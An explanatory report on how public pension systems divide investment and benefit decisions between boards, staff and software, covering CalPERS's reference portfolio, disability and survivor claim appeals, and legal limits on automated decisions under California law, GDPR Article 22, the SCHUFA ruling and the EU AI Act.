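# Automated decision-support in public pension systems: which decisions stay with people, and why

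## Who decides what in a public pension system, and what the software does

A public pension system collects contributions from government workers and their employers, invests the money, and pays the workers an income after they retire. Software now helps with much of that work. It calculates pensions, sorts claims, summarises the reports of investment firms and, in some places, issues decisions without anyone reviewing the individual case. Pension systems therefore have to settle which decisions people must still make. That depends first on who has the power to decide and on what the software does.

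The typical American public pension is a defined-benefit plan, which promises a benefit set by a formula rather than by the balance in a member's own savings account. *Public Pension Governance That Works* (Miller and Funston, 2014) describes Wisconsin's plan, in which the formula pension grows by 1.6% of final average salary for each year of service. A worker who leaves after 30 years with a final average salary of $60,000 would get 48% of that salary, or $28,800 a year.

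State and local pension plans held $6.49 trillion in 2025 and paid $418.25 billion to retirees and their families, according to the Census Bureau (2026). They had more than 37 million members. Governments made about three quarters of that year's $315 billion in contributions and workers made the rest, so a badly run fund can cost taxpayers as well as members. There are more than 5,000 systems, some dating from the nineteenth century, according to Public Plans Data, a database on these plans. Each system developed independently, and the details of who decides what differ, but the broad chain of authority is much the same.

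### The chain of authority

In Colorado, the legislature sets contribution rates, the yearly increase in pensions and the conditions of eligibility in state law. Neither the board nor the staff of Colorado PERA, the state's retirement association, can change them. PERA's *What Roles Do the General Assembly and Board Play at PERA?* followed a quiz in which many people wrongly answered a question about what the board sets. The board's 16 trustees govern the system and answer for it. They write the rules for administration, set priorities and oversee the investments. The staff, more than 300 employees, process contributions, manage the money and pay benefits for over 700,000 members.

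Miller and Funston, who advise pension funds, sorted the 55 largest state funds by how they were governed. In 33 of them, one board governed both investments and benefits through one chief executive. About a fifth had a separate investment organisation with its own board, while another body paid the pensions. In seven, including California's funds for public employees (CalPERS) and teachers (CalSTRS), a chief executive and a chief investment officer each reported directly to the same board. In four states, a single official, typically the treasurer or comptroller, held the responsibility alone. These counts date from 2014 and are now out of date. North Carolina was one of the four, but its $124 billion system passed to a board of trustees on 1 January 2026, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2026).

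Los Angeles County's pension system has two boards. The Board of Retirement dates from 1938, and the Board of Investments followed in 1971. By then, according to LACERA's *Who We Are*, the growth of the county employees' fund had made diversification more important.

Legislatures also control more than benefits. Miller and Funston found that about half the state funds needed legislative approval for their operating budgets, and that most had to follow legal lists of permitted investments. Some had to buy their information systems under ordinary state purchasing rules, although most funds could hire investment managers outside those rules.

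The last group is outside firms. LACERA's *Roles and Responsibilities* describes the usual ones: investment managers, whom the board contracts for specific investments; consultants, who advise on strategy; and a custodian bank, which holds the assets and keeps the official record of them. According to Miller and Funston, the largest American state funds managed only about 44% of their assets with their own staff, compared with more than 80% at the largest Canadian funds. Much of the software that affects a fund's investments may therefore run at companies the board does not control day to day. Reiser and Dugan write in *A Governance Imperative* that both pension funds and their vendors are building AI into core functions.

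### Fiduciary duty and delegation

In most states the trustees are fiduciaries. The Pew Charitable Trusts explain that this means they are legally required to act in the best interest of the plan's participants. LACERA divides this duty into parts that are common across the field. Loyalty means that trustees and staff act only for the members and beneficiaries (the workers, retirees and survivors entitled to payments). Prudence means that they use the care and skill of a sensible person who knows this kind of business, which is a higher standard than the care of an ordinary saver. They must also diversify the investments unless it is clearly prudent not to.

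A board's prudence depends largely on how it reaches its decisions. Pew cites advice from the Chartered Financial Analyst Institute, a professional body for investors, that boards should be able to point to a defensible, repeatable and documented process. The duty covers benefits as well as investments, including the handling of a widow's claim. *The Legal Obligations of Public Pension Plan Governing Boards and Administrators* (Martin, 1990) extends diligence to setting and delivering benefits, and Equable, a group that studies public pensions, places both benefits and investments under the board's fiduciary responsibility.

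Sixteen trustees cannot pay 700,000 members or pick every bond themselves, so boards delegate. Delegating means giving another party authority to decide within set limits, while keeping a duty to choose that party carefully and monitor it. *Pension Plan Governance*, by NCPERS, a national association of public pension funds, says boards commonly delegate asset management, benefits administration, auditing, and the actuarial studies that estimate what the plan will owe. Miller and Funston, two consultants, list nine powers that someone at the top has to hold, including setting the mission, hiring and dismissing the executives, setting investment strategy, and overseeing performance and risk. They count 66 specific authorities under those nine headings.

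Boards have begun to divide decisions about AI in the same way. Singh's (2026) draft for the CalSTRS board, *Development of AI Governance Principles*, leaves management to choose and manage tools and vendors, while the board keeps control of risk limits, accountability rules and reporting thresholds. Singh wants trustees to ask, among other things, what authority they are delegating when they let a system into a material decision. Whether fiduciary law treats software as it treats a human delegate is a separate and harder question.

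### Investment decisions and benefit decisions

Investment decisions range from a policy that may govern the whole fund for years to a trade that may take seconds and involve a tiny fraction of its money. The broadest decisions go into the investment policy statement, where the board records the fund's objectives, its tolerance for risk and the kinds of investment it allows. Next comes allocation, the division of the money among shares, bonds, property and other assets. In Pew's example, the CalPERS board made an allocation decision when it voted in 2014 to give up hedge funds. Someone then has to choose the managers for each part, and the managers or the fund's own staff place the individual trades.

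Each benefit decision concerns one person and applies rules that the legislature has mostly written already. These decisions differ mainly in how much discretion, or room for judgement on the facts, they leave. Calculating a benefit leaves almost none once the salary and service records are right. Deciding eligibility is often as mechanical, though records can be missing or disputed. Disability claims require more judgement because someone has to weigh medical evidence against the demands of a job. Survivors' claims may need only a marriage certificate and a death certificate, or they may depend on whether the job caused the death.

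Different systems give these decisions to different people. At LACERA, a staff division investigates disability applications and makes a recommendation, and the Board of Retirement adjudicates. At LACERS, the city of Los Angeles's own system, the trustees set investment strategy and also approve members' retirement applications, including those for disability, according to LACERS's *Board Members*. In the national Social Security scheme, field offices check the non-medical conditions and a state agency makes the medical determination, with no vote by a board of trustees. *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, from the Social Security Administration (SSA), describes how a claimant who loses can ask the same agency to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, an Appeals Council and finally a federal court.

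### Four kinds of software

The term "AI" is too broad to help determine which decisions should stay with people. Kim reports in *How Public Pension Systems Are Using Artificial Intelligence in 2026* that more than 35% of the public systems that answered a survey use AI for at least one purpose, but that figure could include a tool that edits a newsletter.

The oldest kind is the rules-based system, which applies conditions that people wrote in advance. The same inputs always give the same result, so a claimant can in principle trace how the system reached it. Varma's *Automated decision-making* states that Varma, a Finnish insurer that runs part of the country's statutory earnings-related scheme, issues old-age pension decisions this way. *Automated decision-making* from Ilmarinen, another insurer in that scheme, states that the processing rules must be based on the applicable law and on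 prior consideration. Sources disagree on whether rules-based systems count as AI. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* applies the term to a Catalan system that follows a fixed set of rules, whereas *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats fixed rules as automation without AI. A pension policy that governs "AI" can therefore include or exclude the benefit calculator, depending on how it defines the term.

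In machine learning, people fit a model to past cases instead of writing the conditions themselves, and the model returns a probability or score for a new case. Sohlman, Louhi and Salonen (2024), in *New evaluation tool for predicting disability pension risk*, used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to relate spells of sickness benefit and other background information to the risk of a permanent disability pension among public employees in Finland. Their model estimates risk and does not decide who gets a pension. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) uses a model in processing claims, to screen new disability applications for those that are very likely to succeed and whose medical evidence is easy to obtain. According to SSA's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*, this fast track gets some claimants approved in days instead of months. An SSA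 inventory (2024) lists other models that flag likely overpayments for a technician to check.

Generative AI produces text, code or analysis on request. Singh gives the example of a letter explaining to one teacher how a new law changes her retirement estimate. A staff member has to check the draft against the record, because it may read well but contain a wrong figure. They then edit it where necessary and send it.

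An AI agent carries out a multi-step task on its own, using other software. Singh describes an agent that finds which documents are missing from a member's file, queries the database, contacts the employer for old records and assembles the file. NIRS's *From AI Readiness to Results* (2026), a webinar for public pension systems, showed a team of agents working through the morning queue of an invented fund. Of 18 overnight contacts, the agents turned 13 into draft replies and 4 into memos for named staff, and merged one duplicate. Nothing went to a member until a supervisor approved it. The data were synthetic, and the consultants who gave the demonstration called such workflows leading edge for public pensions, a goal rather than what the average system does now. This vendor demonstration illustrates how the work might go but does not show that agents do it well.

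Singh says that governance should cover the systems that "create" and "act". Taken literally that leaves out prediction, the kind that already decides whose claim a Social Security examiner opens first. (Singh's own scenarios for the CalSTRS trustees include a tool that ranks members' requests by urgency, so the omission may be loose wording.)

### Deciding, reviewing and monitoring

A person can have one of three roles when working with any of this software. They can make the decision themselves, using a calculation, summary or score as decision-support alongside other information. They can review an output, with the power to change it before it takes effect. Or they can monitor a system that acts by itself, with the power to step in. The EDPS groups review and monitoring under "human oversight", but the difference matters to claimants because a letter that needs review isn't sent while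 the reviewer is off sick, whereas a monitored system sends letters even when nobody is there to monitor it.

An invented case involves all four kinds of software and all three human roles of monitoring, reviewing and deciding. A county mechanic of 52 applies for disability retirement after a back operation fails. A rules-based system confirms his years of service and calculates his benefit. No one checks his individual calculation, but a supervisor monitors the system's error reports. A machine-learning model scores the application as a probable approval and moves it up the queue, also without anyone approving the move. A software agent finds that the employer never sent a description of his duties and drafts a request for it. If a clerk must release the request, the clerk reviews it; if it goes out automatically and the clerk sees a log, the clerk monitors. A generative tool then summarizes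 the medical file, and an investigator checks the summary against the originals before relying on it. The investigator recommends approval, and the board decides by vote.

Suppose the office adds a program that outputs either "approve" or "refuse". The examiner might read the evidence, form a view and treat the output as one more opinion before deciding. Or the program might prepare a finished determination, which the examiner reviews and can change before it goes out. Or the letter might go out at once while a supervisor monitors the totals, in which case the mechanic has received an automated decision that no person took part in. His letter could be identical in all three cases. For claims on Social Security's fast track, the regulation requires a designated examiner to make the determination, according to the copy that J. J. Keller (2023) publishes.

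Job titles are a poor guide to the role someone plays in a decision. A board that adopts its staff's recommendation after a short look has arguably reviewed the case more than decided it, even without software. Software can reduce the human role further. The EDPS warns that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, whatever their formal roles. It recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

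More recent guidance from the EDPS (2026) ties the strength of oversight to risk, with formal and robust checks where a decision could seriously harm someone's rights and lighter ones elsewhere. Pension trustees cannot tell from this guidance how much oversight a disability refusal, a recalculated pension or a change of investment manager needs. They still need to know whether a person must make each of these decisions, review it before it takes effect, or only monitor the system that makes it.

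## Investment decisions that boards keep

Before AI arrived, boards had already largely settled which investment decisions they would keep. They vote on policy and leave the choice of individual shares, bonds and buildings to staff and outside firms. In California, *Section 31595* of the Government Code lets county boards "invest, or delegate the authority to invest" their funds. The section dates from 1984, according to the California Court of Appeal in *Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association v. County of Los Angeles* (2024). CalPERS employed at least ten portfolio managers by the time a state court ruled on their salaries in *Westly v. California Public Employees' Retirement System Board of Administration* (Blease, 2003). Software that picks securities would therefore mostly take over work that trustees delegated long ago to staff and outside managers.

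### CalPERS's reference portfolio

CalPERS changed how it divides investment decisions between its board and staff on 1 July 2026. Until then, the board set a target for each type of asset, with a range around it, and staff invested within the ranges. For example, CalPERS announced that the board had voted to raise the target for private investments, which do not trade on a public exchange, from 33% of the fund to 40%. Staff now decide that share, and the board's Investment Committee votes on two numbers instead.

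One number is the split between shares and bonds in a reference portfolio, a simple mix of public investments that the fund could buy instead of what it holds. CalPERS's *Public Employees' Retirement Fund Investment Policy* (2026) sets the split at 75% global shares and 25% US Treasury bonds. The split reflects how much market risk the committee will accept over the long run, and the committee measures staff's results, after all costs, against the reference portfolio. The other number limits how far staff may depart from that mix, and is set at 400 basis points (4 percentage points) of "active risk".

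Investment Office staff make all the decisions between those numbers and the individual trade, including how much to put into property or private equity, which strategies to run and which managers to hire. They work within a few other limits, such as a cap on borrowing at 20% of the fund's net value. Formally, the committee delegates daily decisions to the chief executive, who delegates them to the chief investment officer, according to CalPERS's *Statement of Investment Policy* (2026).

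### What 400 basis points leaves to staff

CalPERS's *Asset Liability Management* (2025), a staff paper for the June 2025 meeting, defines active risk as the total risk from management's decisions above and beyond the reference portfolio's passive indices. Numerically, active risk is the standard deviation of the difference between the fund's annual return and the reference portfolio's, which measures how widely that difference usually varies. CalPERS estimates it with a model.

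If staff used the whole limit and the yearly gaps between the fund's return and the reference portfolio's followed a bell curve around zero, the fund would finish within 4 percentage points of the reference portfolio in about two years out of three. In a year when the reference portfolio earned 7%, that would be a return between 3% and 11%. The gap would exceed 8 points in about one year in twenty. The trade publication Markets Group put the fund at $556.2 billion before the vote, and 4% of that is about $22 billion.

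Staff have this room so that they can earn more than the reference portfolio. The slides for the June meeting, CalPERS's *Asset Liability Management*, assume 0.2 points of extra return for each point of active risk. At the limit, that comes to 0.8 of a percentage point a year, or about $4.4 billion. This is small beside the yearly swings. At that ratio, the committee would need about a century of results before the average gain stood two standard errors above zero. (The standard error of the average, measured in units of active risk, is one divided by the square root of the number of years, and 0.2 is twice that only after 100 years.)

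In *Asset Liability Management* (November 2025), the paper behind the final vote, CalPERS staff argue that replacing 11 benchmarks with one will make their performance more transparent and so strengthen accountability. The committee will certainly find a shortfall easier to see, but it won't be able to tell from the returns alone, within any trustee's term, whether the result came from skill or luck. The same would be true if a machine made the investment choices.

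The effect on the fund's total risk depends on what staff buy. CalPERS estimates the yearly volatility of the whole fund at 12.7% with 300 basis points of active risk. If staff's departures from the benchmark were uncorrelated with the market, going to 400 would raise the total only to about 13.0%, because uncorrelated risks combine by adding their squares. But private equity is ownership of companies, so it tends to fall when shares fall. With a correlation of one half, the total would reach about 13.4%. That is close to the 13.5% that staff estimated for a reference portfolio with 80% in shares, so a choice left to staff can add almost as much risk as a change in the share allocation that would need a vote.

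It is harder to say whether the change gave staff more power. CalPERS announced that the new approach would give them more flexibility, but according to the November paper for trustees, it requires no more discretion than staff already had. Both statements can be true. The new ceiling is lower than the roughly 450 basis points of active risk that the old ranges together allowed, but staff were using only about 230 and expect to use between 250 and 350. They can also take that risk in whichever assets they prefer, without asking the board to change a target.

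Chief investment officer Stephen Gilmore called the limit strict, according to Markets Group, but exceeding it doesn't force an immediate sale. If active risk exceeds 400 basis points, CalPERS requires staff to notify the committee, explain the cause and discuss possible responses. One reason for this approach is that the estimate can rise when staff have done nothing. For example, if a fund holds 60% in public shares and 40% in private assets, and shares fall by a fifth before private valuations catch up, the private part grows to about 45% of the fund on paper. A new assumption in the model can also change the estimate. Staff develop the method, and the board's general consultant reviews it. The committee decides how much active risk to allow, but relies on software and the people who run it to measure that risk.

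### The committee's other votes

Most of the committee's remaining business is also policy. CalPERS's *Total Fund Policy Review* (2026) lists 17 decisions that staff asked the committee to make at once in June 2026. Staff asked it to adopt the fund's investment beliefs, a divestment policy, principles on governance and sustainability, and separate investment policies for nine funds, including those for judges and legislators. The committee approved the package. Staff then apply the policies case by case, for instance by casting the fund's votes at company meetings in line with the governance principles.

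The committee occasionally votes on a single deal. CalPERS sets dollar limits for each rank of its investment staff. A managing investment director can commit up to $1.25 billion to one private equity fund, and the chief investment officer up to $3 billion. Any larger commitment needs the committee's approval and an outside consultant's opinion to the board. In real estate, the chief investment officer can commit up to $6 billion. These limits are high enough that few deals should reach the committee. For the fund's "opportunistic" programme, staff only have to update the committee on proposals above $3 billion.

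Under a CalPERS clause, private equity commitments that the chief investment officer could have approved go back to the committee if the post is vacant. The authority doesn't pass automatically to the analysts or to whatever system prepared the deal. CalPERS wrote the clause for vacancies, not for AI, but it ties the largest delegated decisions to a person whom the board can question.

### CalSTRS and the Norwegian fund

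At CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension system, the board sets benchmarks for the whole fund and for each type of asset. CalSTRS (2025) uses the gap between results and benchmarks to identify what managers and allocation decisions added or lost. In the year to June 2025, the whole fund earned 8.5% against a benchmark of 8.4%. Real estate fell 4.2 points short of its benchmark, while private equity beat its own by 1.5 points. Trustees who saw only the total would have missed both differences. This is a drawback of CalPERS's single benchmark, although its staff will still report on individual strategies.

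Norway has a similar division, but between its finance ministry and its central bank. The Ministry of Finance is formally responsible for the Government Pension Fund Global and sets its mandate, and Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the money. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 28*, the benchmark is 70% shares and 30% bonds, the government takes material changes in strategy to parliament, and the bank makes its investment decisions independently of the ministry. The bank's investment arm is adding AI to its part of this work, but says technology will "augment our judgment, not replace it".

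The bank has much less room than CalPERS's staff. The ministry limits expected relative volatility, a measure comparable to active risk, to 1.25 percentage points, against 4 at CalPERS. The bank was using only 0.3 points on 30 June 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Risk management*. Even that comes to about NOK 64 billion in a fund of NOK 21,300 billion, the size given in European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* (2026). The ministry also sets ranges by type of asset, such as 60–80% for shares and no more than 7% for unlisted real estate, while CalPERS has just given up targets of that sort.

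Despite its name, the Norwegian fund is a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance, the government pays its oil and gas revenues into the fund and spends from it through the national budget. Retirees have no personal claim on it, and officials do not award pensions from it. It can therefore illustrate how to divide investment decisions, but not how to decide benefit claims.

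### The legal basis in California

Section 17 of *Article XVI* of the California Constitution gives a public retirement board "plenary authority and fiduciary responsibility" for investing the money and administering the system. It imposes the usual fiduciary duties, ranks the duty to members and beneficiaries above any other, and requires trustees to minimise employers' contributions. *Section 20190* of the California Government Code gives the CalPERS board "exclusive control" of investment, and *Section 22203* of the California Education Code gives the CalSTRS board the same control. Both statutes let the board make any investment that is prudent in its "informed opinion", within the limits of the constitution and other law.

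Voters wrote these powers into the constitution in 1992 to keep politicians away from the fund's money. The ballot measure declared that trustees must be "free from political meddling and intimidation". The governor and legislature had balanced the state budget partly at CalPERS's expense. The state paid its contributions monthly until 1990, then moved to quarterly payments and later to payments six months in arrears. In 1991 the legislature also transferred the fund's actuarial work to the governor, as Blease recounts.

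The legislature can still limit this power by prohibiting certain investments in the public interest, so boards do not make every divestment decision. LACERA reports that the California Supreme Court has also held that Los Angeles County keeps the final say over the pay and job classes of its pension system's staff.

Voters in this history were choosing between trustees and politicians, and software was not at issue. They made the board responsible for investment decisions but did not tell it which tools to use. State law does specify that CalPERS's board can delegate to a committee of its own members or to its executive officer, according to CalPERS's list of the board's powers.

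Norway's parliament endorses its fund's investment strategy, whereas California's constitution protects such decisions from the legislature. Ownership of the money helps explain the difference. California's assets are held in trust for members and beneficiaries, so a legislature that spends them takes money from those people. Norway's fund belongs to the nation, which parliament represents.

### Why strategy stays at the top

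The Norwegian Ministry of Finance says the fund's owners should endorse the share held in equities because it affects overall risk more than any other decision. In its white paper on *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025), the ministry adds that operational decisions belong close to the markets. Parliament can spend months debating a 70% equity share, but decisions such as when to sell a bond have to be made too quickly for parliamentary debate.

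Members, employers and taxpayers are among those who would bear a loss at CalPERS. Blease notes that if the fund cannot cover state employees' pensions, the state has to find the money elsewhere. The choice of a reference portfolio also affects what employers and workers pay now, through the discount rate. Actuaries use this rate to convert future pensions into a cost today, and it depends on the return they expect. A pension payment of $100 due in 20 years costs about $26.80 today at a rate of 6.8%, and about $27.30 at 6.7%. Across a whole system, lowering the rate by a tenth of a point raises contributions.

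In November 2025 staff showed the committee what each option would mean:

| Shares / bonds | Median expected return | Range of forecasts | Yearly volatility | Loss on $500bn in a repeat of 2007–09 | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 6.8% | 5.0–8.1% | 11.9% | $199bn | 6.7% |
| 75 / 25 | 6.9% | 5.0–8.3% | 12.7% | $213bn | 6.8% |
| 80 / 20 | 7.0% | 5.1–8.4% | 13.5% | $226bn | 6.8% |

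Each step up in shares adds a tenth of a point to the median forecast, while the forecasters disagree by more than three points. Staff recommended 75/25 but also called 70/30 and 80/20 prudent. So the board could not choose based on the forecasts and the legal standard of prudence alone. It still had to decide whether to accept an extra $14 billion of possible loss to avoid higher contributions now. That is a choice about who should bear which risk, and I can't see how a more accurate forecast would settle it.

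Public meetings matter for the same reason. CalPERS describes stakeholder comments as critical to its policy review. Trustees first read the new policies in March 2026 and voted in June. Between the meetings, staff revised the drafts in response to the committee's feedback, adding the sustainability of the pension to the fund's objectives and making certain reports more frequent. At the June meeting, the committee heard public comment on the review and told staff to supply historical data on active risk, according to CalPERS's *Investment Committee Meeting Summary* (2026).

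The trustees made the decision, though staff had arguably left them little to decide. They adopted the two numbers that staff had recommended, from options that staff had drawn up. Earlier briefings had included portfolios with 50% and 90% in shares, but only as illustrations, and staff had said that they did not recommend adopting either. Still, the trustees saw the alternatives and their costs, and could have voted for another one. They are also accountable for the choice in a way that the staff who prepared the table are not.

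### Where AI could inform these votes

AI tools could help prepare much of the material for these votes. They could collect forecasts from many firms and flag where the assumptions differ. They could test each reference portfolio against thousands of market histories and estimate the contributions a particular city would owe. When reported active risk rises, they could separate the effect of new investments from that of late valuations or a change in the model. They could also check the nine fund policies for contradictions, or summarise the documents on a deal too large for staff to approve.

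Other votes depend less on analysis. A tool can list a fund's holdings in an industry and estimate the cost of selling them, but trustees still have to decide whether their duty to members allows a sale. CalPERS describes managing its assets as a matter of "judgment in the face of considerable uncertainty" and warns against treating its investment beliefs as a checklist. Boards may have reason to be careful about giving such beliefs to a model, which could quickly apply them as a checklist.

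Choosing which options to put before trustees needs at least as much care as the final vote. A tool that screens out options beforehand influences the decision, even though the trustees still vote. A board could ask staff to show which options the tool removed and how the ranking changes under different assumptions. It could also ask its consultants to work from a separate model. CalPERS pays Wilshire and Meketa, its board's consultants, to check the active-risk model and how staff build the portfolio. If staff and consultants came to rely on the same software, the committee would lose much of the value of a second opinion.

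## Benefit decisions that need a person, and the laws that say so

A benefit decision can determine one family's income for decades, while a vote on the mix of shares and bonds affects every member a little. Some legislatures have required a person to take part in benefit decisions. How much that person can contribute depends on how much discretion the decision allows.

### From calculation to appeal

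Calculating the pension leaves the least room for judgment. Suppose a member retires after 30 years with a final average salary of $90,000, under a plan that pays 2% of salary for each year of service. Her pension is 30 × 2% × $90,000 = $54,000 a year. If a clerk or a program uses 1.9% by mistake, she gets $51,300. Over 25 years of retirement, she loses $67,500 before any increases, or about $86,500 if pensions rise by 2% a year.

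That calculation does not call for judgement because it has one right answer, and an official who thought 1.95% was fairer would be wrong. People can still check the result by calculating it another way or by asking why a whole group of pensions came out 5% low. Checking the group matters most when software does the calculations, because one wrong entry in a table affects everyone on that formula. A thousand retirees with this member's record would lose a total of $2.7 million a year from such an error.

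Calculating a pension requires judgement mostly in choosing the inputs. Suppose $6,000 of her $90,000 was an allowance for extra duties, and the plan's rules are unclear about whether such allowances count. Leaving it out would cost her $3,600 a year, more than the misread factor did. Someone has to decide whether the allowance counts, and a rules-based system can then apply either answer perfectly.

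Officials must also be able to show how they reached a figure. In January 2026 an administrative law judge, who hears disputes between citizens and state agencies, ruled that CalPERS had waited too long to recover money from a group of retirees. The judge also criticised CalPERS for failing to produce evidence for its calculations, according to a law firm's openly hostile account of the case in PublicCEO (2026).

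Decisions about ordinary retirement involve slightly more discretion, though good records are usually enough to settle them. Systems in Finland and Brazil issue some of these decisions automatically. The remaining disputes are often about deadlines. For example, a CalPERS *Proposed Decision* concerns a prison department employee's late request to change her service retirement. Software can easily detect that a request is late, but section 20160 of California's Government Code lets the board correct some mistakes by members if they came from "excusable neglect", and a person has to judge whether the member's excuse is good enough.

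Disability retirement requires much more judgement. Section 20026 of the same code defines disability as incapacity for the member's duties that is expected to last at least 12 months or end in death. The board must determine this from "competent medical opinion", but the employer decides for local police and firefighters.

The invented county mechanic with the failed back operation shows how hard this can be. Suppose his surgeon says he can't lift more than 20 pounds, while a doctor who examined him once for the pension system puts the limit at 50. His job description mentions occasional 60-pound lifts, but his supervisor says colleagues usually help. The examiner has to decide which doctor is more convincing, whether a lift that others can share is really one of his duties, and whether another operation might let him work again within a year. The mechanic could lose his whole disability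 pension, rather than 5% of it. The examiner can't check her answer by rerunning the file, as she could with the $54,000, and a careful colleague might disagree with her.

A disputed survivor claim can be even harder, because the member has died and can't explain. A man may have named his first wife on a form, then divorced, remarried and never updated it. Other disputes are about an old calculation. CalSTRS's *Consideration of Proposed Administrative Decision (Darryl Bolke)* (2022) concerns a husband's appeal after the system tried to correct the benefit he received through his wife's pension and recover past overpayments. The judge found that CalSTRS hadn't shown the period, factors or formula it used to decide whether she had been a part-time teacher, and ruled for the husband. CalSTRS staff asked the board's Appeals Committee to reject the ruling and send the case back for more evidence.

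Appeals leave the most room for discretion, even when the original decision left little. The claimant has disputed that decision, so someone has to hear the objection and may have to decide what a rule means before applying it.

### How a claim reaches the CalPERS board

A staff division at CalPERS handles disability and survivor benefits. A member who disputes its decision can get a hearing before a judge from the Office of Administrative Hearings, a separate state body. The judge then sends the CalPERS board a proposed decision, which the board can adopt, change in minor ways or reject. Hearings can take time. In the case covered by CalPERS's *Proposed Decision* on a prison employee's reinstatement from disability retirement, the judge heard the case in September 2025 and again in December.

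On 17 June 2026 the CalPERS board adopted six proposed decisions in a single motion, according to the meeting transcript, *Board of Administration Open Session* (2026). Staff had asked for minor changes to four. All eleven trustees and deputies who voted were in favour, and none discussed a case in open session. One of the six was CalPERS's *Proposed Decision* on whether to accept a prison department employee's application for industrial disability retirement, a pension for a disability caused by the job. A judge had heard that case by video in February.

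California's open-meeting law lets boards deliberate on such appeals in private, so the transcript doesn't show how closely the trustees had read the files or whether their vote was a rubber stamp. A person had already considered the claimants' cases, because a judge had heard them. The trustees' vote made the board responsible for the results.

The CalPERS transcript for April shows that the trustees had adopted three other decisions "as the Board's own decision" and denied a petition to reconsider a fourth person's case. They also withdrew the repayment case that the retirees had won, because the parties had settled. Trustee Yvonne Walker asked whether the board should still make the judge's ruling a precedent for later cases. A staff attorney told her that the board couldn't discuss this because it wasn't on the agenda. Her question concerned future claimants, and a reviewer who only checks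 outputs for errors would have little reason to ask it.

A final decision by a board doesn't always favour the member. Slote Law, a law firm, describes a case in which a judge found that CalPERS had underpaid a member and his widow by more than $3 million. CalPERS rejected the judge's proposed decision and chose to decide for itself, from the record, whether it owed the money. In 2009 the Court of Appeal held that an agency that does this can't wait more than 100 days to order the hearing transcript.

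Members can take the board's decision to court. In a disability case published by FindLaw, an administrative law judge and then a trial court agreed with CalPERS that a member was barred from applying. The appeals court decided the legal question for itself because nobody disputed the facts.

In New York, one elected official, the comptroller, has the role that the board has in California. The New York State Senate's *Procedure for retirement* (2014), section 74 of the state's retirement law, gives the comptroller "exclusive authority" to decide all applications for benefits. The comptroller must examine the facts of each application and can employ experts and call witnesses, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Retirement & Social Security Law Section 74*. In practice, other people do much of this work. In New York Courts' *Matter of Huntington v DiNapoli*, the retirement system denied a disability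 claim because it was too late, and a hearing officer upheld the denial. The comptroller accepted the hearing officer's findings, and the court confirmed the result.

These California and New York statutes specify who must decide but don't mention software. A board or comptroller could probably use a program to prepare the file, but a system that issued final refusals on its own would be hard to reconcile with either law.

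### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a statutory pension plainly has legal effects, and so, most likely, does setting its amount. The article covers software that follows fixed rules as well as machine learning.

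A pension system can still automate such a decision if EU or national law authorises this and includes suitable safeguards for the person's rights. Finland has passed such a law. The other two exceptions, for contracts and explicit consent, fit a statutory pension less well. Under those two, Article 22 itself guarantees that the person can have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision, whereas a legislature that authorises automation has to write the safeguards into its own law.

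Disability decisions are harder to automate because the claims consist largely of health data, which an old-age claim may not need at all. A decision under any of the exceptions can use health data only if the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards must be in place in either case. Privacy law is therefore strictest about one of the decisions that involve the most discretion, although the strictness is based on how sensitive the data are.

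### The SCHUFA ruling

Organisations could easily avoid Article 22 if they only needed a person to give final approval. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this problem in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data and the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how scoring worked but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

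The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have little protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency that could would say it hadn't made a decision.

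Suppose an outside company scores disability claims from 0 to 100, and pension staff refuse nearly everyone who scores below 40. The company has probably made an automated decision under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, even though an examiner signs each refusal letter. If examiners often read the medical file and approve people who score below 40, the score looks more like decision-support.

The court set no percentage of agreement above which a decision counts as automated, and the percentage alone wouldn't show whether a person had decided. Examiners might agree with an accurate score 95 times in 100 because they read every file and reached the same result, or because they had stopped reading. A pension system would need to record what its examiners looked at, how often they departed from the score, and why.

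SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, so it is less clear how far the ruling applies when the same office both produces the score and decides the claim. Even without the ruling, Article 22 might apply to that office if the examiner's part in the decision is only nominal.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by their intended use and puts its heaviest ongoing duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses, including AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

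The listing probably covers a statutory earnings-related pension scheme, even if an insurer runs it for the state. Its wording could suggest welfare payments more than pensions, but recital 58, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, mentions social security benefits and protection in old age. Coverage is less certain for a pension that a public employer provides as part of its workers' pay.

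Ordinary benefit calculators are probably outside the AI Act. According to its recitals, the Act's definition of AI shouldn't cover systems that run automatically on rules defined only by people. If such a program misread 2% as 1.9%, the Act wouldn't apply, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to the resulting decision.

Article 6 exempts some systems that would otherwise count as high-risk if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, and improvements to work a person has finished. It also covers tools that detect patterns in past decisions, if they don't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.

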